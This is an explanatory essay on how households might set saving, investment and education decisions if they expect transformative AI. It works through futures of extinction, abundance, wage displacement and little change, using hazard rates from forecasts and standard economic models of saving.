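# How households should save, invest and educate children when they expect transformative AI

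## What a household has to decide, and under which possible futures

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it within their working lives disagree about what it means for their money. Nate Soares, who heads a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has put nothing into a retirement account for about ten years because he thinks AI will probably kill everyone (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Elon Musk expects such plenty that retirement savings "won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Some economists see a reason to save more. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households that expect transformative AI save far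 more than before, because they expect wages to go soon to whoever controls the machines.

A household with children has to decide how much of this year's income to save, whether to hold its savings in cash, bonds, shares or a house, and how much to spend on its children's education, including both fees and the earnings a young person gives up while studying. Each decision gives up something now for something later, so each depends on the future, but in different ways. Shares can pay their owners even if nobody has a job, while skills and education, which economists call human capital and value by the earnings they will bring, pay only as long as employers pay people to work.

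### Four futures

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers two possible futures. In one, transformative AI is "aligned", meaning it pursues the goals people want it to pursue, and it pushes world economic growth above 30% a year. In the other, AI is "unaligned" and causes human extinction. At 30% a year, the world economy would be almost fourteen times larger after a decade, compared with about 22% larger at the 2% a year typical of rich countries.

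That is an average, and a particular household may do much worse. A household shares in the growth if it owns part of what is growing, or if governments pass on some of the proceeds. Otherwise it may lose its wages during the greatest boom in history. The good case therefore has to be split in two, according to whether the household shares in the growth. A fourth case is needed in case AI turns out to be one more useful technology.

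| Future | What happens to the household | What a dollar saved today is worth then |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI kills everyone | Nothing |
| Abundance | AI makes the household so rich that its old savings are small change | Very little, though it still buys things |
| Displacement | Most wages disappear; owned assets keep or gain value | More than today, because it replaces lost pay |
| Little change | Work, pay and retirement go on much as before | What an ordinary retirement plan assumes |

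Only the first row is beyond dispute, and even there, savings can pay for a broken boiler or a spell out of work until that future arrives.

Economists attack the abundance row most. Allison Schrager, in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, argues that people would need savings even if AI proved unlike any earlier invention. If AI cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. They will also want human carers, whose wages will probably rise because machines cannot replace them. In Musk's scenario everyone can have whatever they want, so he and Schrager disagree about whether the things old people most want to buy will stay scarce. Schrager's fast-growth case also assumes growth of less than 30% a year, so her column is a better argument against counting on abundance than against the claim that savings would lose their importance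 if it came.

On displacement, the essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labour. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do.) An employer who once had to hire a person can buy computing power instead, so money can do more than before and labour loses bargaining power. The essay therefore rejects the common claim that money will lose its point once machines can do everything.

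Two things limit how far a household can rely on this. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the household's share of total consumption falls after a sudden leap in AI that people survive. The household in that model can never buy some of the equity in AI, so owning listed shares only partly protects it. Prices will also move unevenly. *The Economics of Transformative AI* raises the possibility that computers and robots get cheaper while energy, food and housing get more expensive, and a family that has lost its wages spends most of its money on energy, food and housing.

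Many households already have little to fall back on. Greenberg Gelbwaser (2025) compared OECD countries' exposure to labour-market risks from generative AI, and lists low household savings as one characteristic of the countries that policy could help most.

### Five ideas from economics

Marginal utility is the extra welfare from one more unit of spending, and it falls as spending rises. An extra fifty dollars does more for a student short of money, who can buy several days of dinners with it, than for a surgeon, who would soon forget about it.

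Consumption smoothing means moving money from years when it adds little welfare to years when it adds more. A teacher who is paid for only ten months of the year sets aside part of each cheque for the summer, and people saving for retirement do the same over forty years. Smoothing can also mean borrowing against future income, as a medical student does when she expects to earn a doctor's salary. This is why Chow and colleagues expect people to save less under both of their futures. People have less reason to put money aside if they expect AI to make them rich later, or if they expect it to kill them.

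Risk aversion, written γ, measures how fast marginal utility, the value of an extra dollar, falls as spending rises. A homeowner who pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire is risk averse, because a dollar is worth more to them after the house has burned down than in an ordinary year. In the standard model, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who spends c, which gives rough numbers for the table above. If a household's spending rises fourteenfold, about what a decade of 30% growth would bring if the household kept pace, an extra dollar is worth a fourteenth of what it is worth now with γ = 1, the value in Maresca's model, and about a two-hundredth with γ = 2. If spending halves because the wages have gone, an extra dollar is worth twice as much with γ = 1 and four times as much with γ = 2. The standard model also uses γ to set how strongly people smooth consumption,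 which simplifies the mathematics but may not hold for real people.

Time preference (ρ) is the rate at which a person discounts future welfare merely because it is later. Someone who prefers a restaurant meal tonight to the same meal next month, even when both are certain, has a positive ρ. Maresca's households discount next year's welfare by about 1%. Some people defend a far higher rate on philosophical grounds. One contributor to the forum discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement* argues that if a self is only psychological continuity, saving for a distant retirement is close to saving for somebody else's.

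The real interest rate, r, is the return on a safe loan after inflation. If a savings account pays 5% while prices rise by 3%, the saver can buy about 2% more at the end of the year, so r, the reward for waiting to spend, is about 2%.

### From a timeline to a yearly risk

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives. Saving models need the same belief in another form, the hazard rate h: the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h stays the same from year to year, the chance that nothing has happened after t years is e^(−ht). Someone who gives a probability p to arrival within T years therefore has a hazard rate of

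h = −ln(1 − p) / T.

For even odds the top of the fraction is 0.693. A 50% chance within 24 years works out at 0.693/24, or about 2.9% a year, and a 50% chance within 5 years at 0.693/5, or about 13.9% a year. (These are continuous rates, like continuously compounded interest. The chance over one full year is slightly lower, at 2.8% and 12.9%.)

The higher rate lowers the chance of finishing a plan before transformative AI arrives, and the proportional drop is larger for longer plans. A worker 5 years from retirement has an 87% chance of retiring before then at the lower rate and a 50% chance at the higher. For a six-year-old who would finish a degree at 22, the chances are 63% and 11%. For a worker 35 years from retirement, they are 36% and less than 1%. People of different ages can therefore expect the same timeline and still face quite different problems.

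Real timelines seldom have a constant hazard. In August 2026 one forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, gave a 60% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecast implies a hazard of about 27% a year up to 2030 and, if nothing has happened by then, 13.9% a year afterwards. A falling hazard makes sense because each year without an automated coder is some evidence that the obstacles are bigger than they looked. A savings plan built on today's hazard rate will therefore need changing even if there is no news.

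### What forecasters expect, and of what

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives the longer of two current forecasts. It reports an April and May survey of a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

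Both dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% than 50%, and the hazard rate is about 2.1% a year, not 2.9%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Scaled down the same way, those figures imply a hazard rate of roughly 1.7% a year until 2039 and 2.6% to 2.7% from then until 2065. Combining medians like this is crude, but it shows that the experts as a group expect the hazard rate to rise before it falls.

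*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, gives a far shorter forecast. All the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, or about 31% to 60% over a single year. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a household that thinks governments may step in should lower these numbers. As recently as August, the most bullish forecaster in the group put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The biggest reason for the change was a report by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate,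 mostly because of AI.

It is hard to know how much weight each forecast deserves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts by less. In the panel's own survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. That is a reason to suspect 2050 is too late, though errors about software benchmarks may not carry over to a milestone that covers every office job.

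Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. The milestones above all concern what AI can do, but none is transformative AI, and none covers plumbing or nursing. A family's wages and savings change when employers and governments act on the new abilities, which could take months or many years.

### Why the date settles little

A household that scales its retirement saving by the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by retirement could be left short under displacement, when it needs the money most. At a hazard of 13.9%, a thirty-year-old who followed this rule would save almost nothing. The rule makes sense only if savings become worthless as soon as AI arrives, which is true under extinction and nearly true under abundance, but not under displacement.

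In Maresca's model, whether households save more or less depends on who receives the earnings from AI labour. In one version, every household receives an equal share of the work that AI takes over, and people save less than before, even running down their wealth for the first 5 to 12 years. In the other, AI labour goes to households in proportion to their wealth, and saving starts at around 80% of output. Maresca calls that figure extreme, and no real population would save that much. Both versions use the same arrival dates and 30% growth rate, and differ only in who receives those earnings.

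The chance a household gives to extinction can also matter more than when it expects transformative AI to arrive. The yearly risk of extinction from AI is roughly the hazard rate (the chance that transformative AI arrives that year) multiplied by the chance that its arrival causes extinction. A person whose median forecast for arrival is 24 years away, and who thinks extinction is 80% likely on arrival, faces a risk of 2.3% a year. Someone with a 5-year median who puts extinction at 10% faces 1.4%, so the person with the longer timeline has more reason to spend now.

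There is less evidence about how likely each future is than about when transformative AI will arrive. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is broader than the table's extinction row, since people who lose power may survive and still need money. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity, and a 30% chance that it will matter less. This suggests that little change deserves real weight over the next fourteen years. Of the same experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.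 A positive effect on the country could still mean either abundance or displacement for a particular family. Excluding extinction, the value of a saved dollar differs most between those two futures.

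## How much to save if AI may bring extinction or abundance

Extinction and abundance both weaken the case for saving. How far a household should cut its saving depends on how likely it thinks those outcomes are and, more than one might expect, on how much it minds uneven spending.

### Saving for years that may never come

People have always had to save for years they might not live to see. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, added an unknown date of death to the standard model of saving over a lifetime. The household plans its spending for every future year, and each year's welfare counts in proportion to the chance of being alive to enjoy it. In the simple version in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, lifetime welfare is

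U = q₁u(c₁) + q₂u(c₂) + …

where c is a year's spending, u(c) is the welfare it brings, and q is the chance of living to that year. With a constant hazard, q shrinks by the same proportion every year.

A plan is as good as it can be when moving a dollar from one year to the next would not improve it. A dollar spent this year adds c₁^(−γ) to welfare. A dollar saved for a year becomes 1 + r dollars, each of which adds c₂^(−γ). The household marks that down by ρ because it comes later, and by h because it may not come at all. Under the best plan, spending and saving the dollar are worth the same:

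c₁^(−γ) = (1 + r)(1 − ρ)(1 − h) × c₂^(−γ)

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + r) is close to r when r is small, gives the yearly growth of planned spending:

growth = (r − ρ − h) / γ

A higher interest rate r rewards waiting, so it shifts spending towards later years. Impatience ρ and the hazard h shift it towards the present, and because h is added to ρ, the risk of not being alive later has the same effect as extra impatience. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, credit Yaari with giving a rigorous basis to Irving Fisher's 1930 claim that the shortness of life makes people impatient. Dividing by γ makes the shift smaller for households that strongly dislike uneven spending.

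If r = 2%, ρ = 1% and γ = 2, a household that sees no risk of extinction plans to increase its spending by 0.5% a year. If it sees a 50% chance of extinction within 24 years, h is 2.9% and planned spending falls by about 1% a year. If it sees a 50% chance within 5 years, h is 13.9% and planned spending falls by about 6.5% a year, reaching 28% of its starting level after 20 years.

Old people already face risks of death this high. In the mortality table that Huang and colleagues use, the yearly death rate passes 2.9% in a person's late seventies and 13.9% in their early nineties. So a thirty-year-old who sees a 50% chance of extinction within 5 years should be about as impatient as a 92-year-old. How big a change that is depends on how impatient people were already, which economists disagree about. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults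 discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while models of whole economies typically use around 5%. Adding 13.9 percentage points would nearly quadruple the 5% rate but raise the 33% rate by less than half.

Even very impatient people may plan to save a good deal for years they are unlikely to reach. Huang and colleagues consider a 65-year-old with $100 of savings, no pension, and a 5% chance of reaching 100. With r equal to ρ and γ = 4, the retiree spends $4.61 in the first year and plans to spend $2.18 at age 100, nearly half as much. With γ = 1, planned spending at 100 would be 5% of spending at 65.

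### Why abundance enters the rule as extinction does

To include abundance, suppose that AI arrives next year with probability h, and that a saved dollar is then worth a fraction v of what it would otherwise be worth. The term (1 − h) in the equation above becomes (1 − h) + hv, or 1 − h(1 − v), so the household should plan as if the hazard were h(1 − v).

Under extinction, v is zero, so the full hazard counts. Under abundance, v approaches zero as the household gets richer. If spending rises fourteenfold, v is about 0.07 with γ = 1 and 0.005 with γ = 2, so a hazard of 13.9% counts as 12.9% or 13.8%, respectively. A household deciding how much to save can therefore add the chance of abundance to the chance of extinction. Two people who agree on when transformative AI will arrive should save about the same amount, even if one expects extinction and the other expects abundance.

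The match is imperfect because wealth takes time to grow. After one year of 30% growth, a household that keeps pace is only 30% richer, and a dollar is still worth 77% of its old value with γ = 1 and 59% with γ = 2. After five years, those figures are 27% and 7%. Someone who retires soon after AI arrives could still need ordinary savings for a while.

The match also holds only if the return on savings stays modest. In Chow and colleagues' benchmark, growth of 30% a year comes with a real interest rate of 31%. A dollar that earns 31% for ten years becomes about fifteen dollars. With γ = 1, each of those is worth a fourteenth as much to the saver as a dollar today, so the saver has lost nothing. A dollar that earns 2% becomes $1.22, which is worth about 9 cents. So v depends on how much the saved dollar has grown as well as on how rich its owner has become, and old savings become trivial only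 if they fail to grow with the rest of the economy. Maresca notes that with γ below 1, saving might rise even if every household received an equal share of AI's work.

### A fifty-fifty chance, and the X% rule

Consider a household that earns 1 now and nothing later, with no interest and no impatience. If it is sure to need its savings, it splits the money evenly and saves 0.5. Now let p be the chance that the savings will matter. Otherwise AI makes them irrelevant, through death or through riches. The household chooses its saving s to make u(1 − s) + p × u(s) as large as possible, which means setting (1 − s)^(−γ) equal to p × s^(−γ). The answer is

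s = p^(1/γ) / (1 + p^(1/γ))

With p = 0.5, the household saves 0.33 if γ = 1, 0.44 if γ = 3 and 0.20 if γ = 0.5. With γ = 3, an extra dollar in a poor old age is worth so much that halving the chance of needing it reduces saving only slightly. With γ = 0.5, the household tolerates uneven spending and spends most of its money in the years it is sure to live through. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually set the corresponding parameter at values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5.

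A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed a simpler rule, in which households estimate the chance, X%, that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save X% of the normal amount. The rule fails under displacement, and it also gives the wrong amount in the case it was designed for, where AI makes savings worthless. The table shows the share of income saved in the example, where the normal share is 0.5.

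| Chance that savings will matter | X% rule | Best with γ = 0.5 | Best with γ = 1 | Best with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

For any γ of 1 or more, the rule gives too little saving at every probability below 100%. With γ = 1, the household wants its later spending to be X% of its present spending, which has risen because it is saving less. At a 50% chance, it spends 0.67 now and saves half that amount, 0.33, for later. Under the rule, it would save only half of its old saving of 0.5, or 0.25. At that probability, the rule would be right for a household with γ of about 0.63.

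The gap is widest for young people who expect transformative AI soon, who would save almost nothing under the rule. Even with a 0.8% chance that savings will matter, a household with γ = 3 in the example would save a third of the normal amount.

A pension narrows the gap between what the rule gives and what the household should save. Suppose the household will receive a pension worth 20% of its present income if the world carries on. It would normally save 40% of its income. With γ = 1 and a 50% chance that the world carries on, it should save 20%, exactly what the rule gives. With a larger pension, the rule would have it save too much. With γ = 3 and the original pension, it should still save 83% of the normal amount, so this pension makes the rule about right only for people who don't much mind uneven spending.

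The rule's author meant it as an approximation. They had started on a more complicated model, but chose a simple rule because people are more likely to use one. Their first calculations suggested saving somewhat more than X% to keep the same confidence of not running out of money. They made exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon and for people with generous matching schemes, and noted that most of their readers were young enough to reconsider later.

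### Which mistake costs more

A household that saves normally and then dies or becomes rich has lived a little more frugally than it needed to, but one that spends everything and then grows old in an ordinary world has nothing to live on. In the standard model with γ of 1 or more, an old age with no money is infinitely bad, so the best plan always includes some saving while there is any chance that savings will matter. Most people have other support, such as a state pension or relatives, so without savings they would have little to live on rather than nothing.

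We can compare smaller mistakes by the share of its spending, now and later, that the household would give up to avoid each one. In the two-period example with no pension, at a 50% chance and with γ = 3, ignoring AI and saving the normal half costs 1.9% of spending, while following the X% rule costs 23%. With γ = 2, the costs are 2.9% and 13%. With γ = 1, normal saving costs 5.5% and the rule only 1.7%. In this example, the rule is therefore a decent approximation when γ is 1 but an expensive one when γ is 2 or 3.

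Households can't easily tell which kind they are. Trammell points out in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that people act as if γ were high when they accept low returns to avoid risk, but as if it were low when they save for a future in which they already expect to be richer. A household planning for AI faces both a risk and a choice between spending now and later, so neither behaviour settles which value to use. Someone who buys a lot of insurance, for example, can't conclude from that alone that they should save as if γ were 3.

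Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recommends saving most, but not all, of the normal amount. This is close to the model's answer for γ of 2 or 3 at even odds, even though Mowshowitz thinks that AGI, if it comes reasonably soon, is very likely to destroy everything of value. Part of the argument is that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or perhaps a month and then stops being enjoyable, which means that marginal utility falls quickly. Mowshowitz also thinks that being unprepared for a normal future causes stress long before that future arrives. The model omits this stress, which makes saving too little worse than the model implies.

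People who borrow heavily because they expect extinction lose more if they are wrong. Mowshowitz asks what someone who owes money in 2033 plans to do if the world has not ended by then. If they intend to repay, they must start preparing now, so the loan lets them spend little extra. If they don't, they need to be very confident that the world will end by 2033.

### When savings keep their value in a rich world

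So far, we have assumed that abundance makes savings nearly worthless because the household runs out of good uses for money. Savings might keep more of their value under abundance for several reasons, but none of these applies to extinction, so they restore only part of the case for saving. Suppose the 50% chance previously assigned to AI making savings irrelevant is split equally between extinction and abundance, and savings keep their full value under abundance. The household in the two-period example should then save 0.43 with γ = 1, up from 0.33.

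Trammell argues that new products could keep an extra dollar valuable even as AI makes people richer. In his example, a society's only consumer good is horses. Each extra horse soon adds almost nothing, and no number of horses would give anyone the life of a middle-class American today, with modern medicine and a smartphone. In his model, welfare depends on the number of distinct products and how much a person spends on each, so an extra dollar is worth (C/L)^(−γ), where C is total spending and L is the range of products. If AI multiplied both C and L by fourteen, a saved dollar would be worth as much as it is now. If spending grew fourteenfold but the range only sevenfold, spending on each product would double, and a saved dollar would be worth half as much with γ = 1 and a quarter as much with γ = 2.

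The growth of the range of products is hard to observe, but Trammell shows how to infer it. In his model, r = ρ + γ × (growth of spending − growth of the range). Suppose spending grows by 2% a year, r exceeds ρ by two points, and the true value of γ is 4. The range must then be growing by 1.5% a year. Such growth would help explain why people who strongly dislike risk still save while expecting to get richer. Marginal utility "will be higher when new products are available", according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023).

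But the same numbers imply that savings would keep their value only if AI widened the range of products faster, relative to growth, than past inventions did. If the range grew in the same proportion to spending as before, a fourteenfold rise in spending would come with about a sevenfold rise in the range. Spending on each product would nearly double, and with γ = 4 a dollar would be worth a fourteenth of its present value, just as it would be with γ = 1 and no new products. A commenter on the forum essay *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* similarly says that new goods have historically softened the fall in marginal utility without reversing it.

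*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives an example in which food production grows by 5% a year and someone then invents string quartets, whose production grows by only 1%. Food becomes so plentiful that people eventually spend almost all their money on quartets, and measured growth falls towards 1% even though people are better off for having them. A household in that economy would be saving for quartets, so it could learn little from the growth of food about what its savings will be worth. A forecast of 30% growth is also a poor guide to the value of savings until the household knows what will stay scarce.

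Nicholas Decker argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that people should save more if goods will improve. If televisions get better without getting more expensive, he argues, a future dollar buys more welfare. But if a television that is twice as good is just like having two televisions, a future dollar buys twice as much while the household values each additional unit less. The dollar's value then changes by a factor of 2^(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly marginal value falls as consumption rises. Its value stays the same if γ = 1 and halves if γ = 2. Decker's conclusion follows if γ is below 1, or if the new good offers something that no quantity of the old one could.

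In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen expects that new goods will make spending very attractive at first, and that abundance will make it less attractive later. If he is right, savings would be most useful in the first few years after AI arrives.

Savings could also stay valuable if people care how their spending compares with other people's, as in models Trammell describes. Someone who became three times richer today might have little use for another dollar, but if everyone else also becomes three times richer over the next forty years, an extra dollar would still improve that person's relative position. Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which welfare depends only on the difference between a person's spending and the average. Growth that raised everyone's spending equally would then give nobody a reason to save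 less. Most people presumably care about both their position and what they buy, so the extreme case is an upper limit on this effect.

Habit works in a similar way, except that people compare their spending with their own past spending. A household that expects AI soon and lives well on money it would otherwise have saved will have less money if AI is late, and will also have become used to spending more.

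If AI made lives much longer, savings meant for twenty years of retirement might have to last sixty. Assuming the household has no other income and earns no interest, it would have a third as much to spend per year, and an extra dollar would be worth three times as much with γ = 1 and nine times as much with γ = 2. Life-extending treatments might also be scarce for some years before they became cheap, and during those years money could buy a longer life. In the forum discussion of interest rates, one commenter expects longer lives to raise the value of a dollar for this reason. Another replies that it depends on the treatment's price, how much more the second extra century costs than the first, and how heavily people discount such distant years.

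The last exception is a household that doesn't share in the gains, as can happen in *Hedging the Singularity*. If total consumption doubles but the household's share of it falls by 60%, the household consumes only 80% of what it did before, so each dollar it saved is worth more to it.

Even a modest chance of being excluded from AI's gains can be a reason to save more, despite a good chance of riches. A household might think its spending is equally likely to rise fourteenfold or fall by half, which is about a sevenfold rise on average. With γ = 2, a saved dollar would still be worth twice as much on average as it is today, because nearly all of its value comes from the bad case. With γ = 1, it would be worth slightly more than today. The prospect of abundance therefore justifies saving less only if the household is confident that it will share in it.

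### Saving for heirs

Parents may save for people who will outlive them, so extinction differs from an ordinary death. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a person who cares only about their own spending adds the risk of their own death to the risk of extinction and treats the two alike. For someone who cares about all their descendants, in a population of constant size, only the second risk matters, because their children can spend the money if they die.

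At 65, the yearly death rate in Huang and colleagues' table is 0.8%. Suppose extinction adds 1.4% a year, as it does for someone who gives even odds to transformative AI within 5 years and a 10% chance of extinction on arrival. For a person with no heirs, the yearly risk of losing the reason to save rises from 0.8% to 2.2%. For a parent who values the children's spending as their own, it rises from zero to 1.4%, because only extinction removes that reason. Such a parent may keep saving for the children when terminally ill, but has less reason to save when expecting extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which each child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so children offset part of the risk of the parent's death but none of the risk of extinction.

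Insurance also cannot offset the risk of extinction. An annuity pays an income for life, and an insurer can offer survivors a higher return because some buyers die early and leave their money in the pool. If the price is fair, the return is r plus the death rate, so the extra return cancels the death rate in the saving rule. Extinction risk does not raise the return, because it adds no money to the pool before extinction and leaves no survivors to collect afterward.

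If AI brings abundance, heirs will be rich, so a bequest would add as little to their welfare as the savings would have added to their parents'. Parents who worry that their children will be shut out of the gains have more reason to leave them something.

### Changing the plan every year

The household in the two-period example chooses only once, but a real household decides again every year, and skipping one year of saving is a much smaller bet than never saving. Imagine a worker with thirty years of equal pay and then twenty years of retirement, with no interest, no pension and no impatience. In a normal world, the worker spends 60% of pay every year and saves the rest. If the worker saves nothing for five years, then decides that AI is not coming and starts saving, they have to spend 7% less from then on than if they had saved from the start. After ten years without saving, they have to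 spend 17% less, and after twenty years, 44% less. After thirty years, they have no savings and no more pay to save from. Interest would make these losses larger, because early savings have the longest to grow.

A young household that puts off saving because it wrongly expects transformative AI soon thus has time to catch up, unlike one near retirement. But it has to notice its mistake within a few years. If it assumes that transformative AI, as long as it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving each year, it won't change its forecast after five years without it, and will still see a 50% chance of arrival in the next five. It can therefore keep postponing saving, with each delay looking reasonable at the time.

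A household that lowers its estimate of the hazard late may also have to cut its spending sharply. Suppose a household lives entirely on its savings and ignores its own mortality, with the same r, ρ and γ as before (2%, 1% and 2). At a hazard of 13.9%, it should spend 8.45% of its savings each year, which uses up the 2% interest and shrinks the fund by 6.45%. After five years it has 72% of its savings left. If it then decides that the hazard is really 2.9%, it should spend only 2.95% of them a year, so it has to cut its spending by about two-thirds at once.

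A household that knows it may change its mind can allow for that from the start. Huang and colleagues compare two retirees who have the same odds of survival today, only one of whom will learn how their mortality is changing and can adjust. That retiree spends slightly more now if γ is above 1, knowing that cutting back later is possible, slightly less if γ is below 1, and the same if γ is 1. The effects are tiny. When mortality is quite volatile, first-year spending rises from 5.02% to 5.06% of savings with γ = 3 and falls from 7.59% to 7.44% with γ = 0.5. The effect could be larger here, because forecasts of AI can shift far more in a few months than a retiree's mortality usually does, but the result doesn't support large changes in spending just because the plan is flexible.

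Saving is easier to reverse than spending, because people can spend their savings later if AI looks close. Even retirement savings are easier to withdraw early than many people assume. Mowshowitz says that emptying a retirement account early in the United States incurs a 10% penalty plus tax and takes about a week, and he thinks the tax advantages outgrow the penalty after not that many years. A commenter on the forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* adds that savers with a Roth 401(k), a workplace account that holds already taxed income, can sometimes move the money and withdraw their own contributions without paying more tax.

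A household that has saved too little needs years of further pay to catch up. It can't rely on catching up later if AI might end its wages before it changes its mind.

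## How much to save if AI may take away wages

Even a modest chance that AI will take away a household's wages can justify saving a lot. This can be true even if extinction, which is a reason to save less, is equally likely.

### Saving against a lost wage

Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because their future income is uncertain. Take a household with log utility (γ = 1) that earns 1 now and 1 later, with no interest and no impatience. If both wages are certain, it saves nothing, because its spending is already even. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes the second wage. The household chooses its saving s to make

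ln(1 − s) + 0.7 ln(1 + s) + 0.3 ln(s)

as large as possible. At the best s, a dollar is worth as much spent now as it is on average later:

1/(1 − s) = 0.7/(1 + s) + 0.3/s

The answer is about 0.32, so the household saves nearly a third of its income.

Part of this saving smooths consumption, because the second wage now averages only 0.7. A household certain to earn 0.7 later would save 0.15. The other 0.17 is precautionary, because the value of an extra dollar rises more when spending falls than it drops when spending rises by the same amount. With γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth 1 to someone who spends 1, 2 to someone who spends 0.5, and 0.67 to someone who spends 1.5. A coin toss between spending 0.5 and 1.5 leaves average spending at 1 but raises the average value of an extra dollar to 1.33.

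How much a household should save depends on how AI spreads the loss of wages across workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models each job as a bundle of tasks that needs a person until AI can do every core task. As automation nears completion, total pay can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A household's risk is then closer to a 30% chance of losing all its pay than to a certain 30% pay cut, and it calls for about twice as much saving as the certain cut would.

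A 5% chance of losing the second wage makes the household save 0.15, and even a 1% chance makes it save 0.07.

If a 30% chance of extinction replaces part of the chance of an ordinary future, the household has a 40% chance of keeping its wage, a 30% chance of losing it and a 30% chance of dying. Its saving then falls only from 0.32 to 0.28. If its job were safe, the same chance of extinction would make it want to borrow 0.18 against its second wage.

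Extinction has so little effect on saving because it mostly removes futures in which the household would have been comfortable. When the household saves 0.32, an extra saved dollar is worth 0.76 if it keeps its wage and 3.13 if it doesn't. Weighted by the probabilities of these outcomes, 70% and 30%, the values are 0.53 and 0.94. The future without a wage therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the expected value of saving another dollar. With γ = 3, that future accounts for almost all of the value. The household then saves about 0.405, and adding extinction lowers this by only 0.002.

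The result depends on which futures extinction replaces. If extinction is equally likely whether or not AI would have taken the household's wage, the chance of surviving without a wage falls from 30% to 21%, and saving falls to 0.23.

How much to save depends even more on what the household would live on without a wage. So far we have assumed it would have only its savings, which is the worst case. The table shows the share of income saved if the household would also receive some support, such as benefits or help from relatives.

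| Support after losing the wage | 30% chance of losing it | The same, plus 30% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% of the old wage | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 50% of the old wage | 0.11 | 0 |

If the household can count on half its old pay, the two risks cancel exactly, and it saves the same amount as it would without AI. A couple with one secure income may be in roughly this position. A single parent whose relatives all work in the same threatened industry is closer to the top row.

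Young workers have the most to gain from precautionary saving, because someone close to retirement has few wages left to lose and should already have savings. If the second wage is only 0.2, the household saves 0.40 even when that wage is certain, and a 30% chance of losing it raises saving only to 0.44.

### Survivable disasters and interest rates

Economists have found that the risk of a survivable disaster affects an economy's interest rate differently from the risk of the world ending. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that people accept low returns on safe assets because they fear something like another Great Depression. Many economists thought this required disasters to be implausibly common or severe, so Barro (2006) counted them in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*. Across 35 countries in the twentieth century, output per person fell by at least 15%, and by as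 much as 64%, on 60 occasions, excluding the aftermaths of wars. This implies a 1.7% chance per country per year. Most of the falls coincided with the two world wars or the Depression.

Suppose a disaster with yearly probability p would cut people's spending by a share b. After the disaster, a dollar is worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as in an ordinary year. A safe bond that pays out next year is therefore worth more today, people want to hold more of them, and the interest rate on them falls by

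p[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

For extinction, zero replaces (1 − b)^(−γ) because money has no value to people after they die. The expression becomes −h, so an extinction hazard of h raises the interest rate by h.

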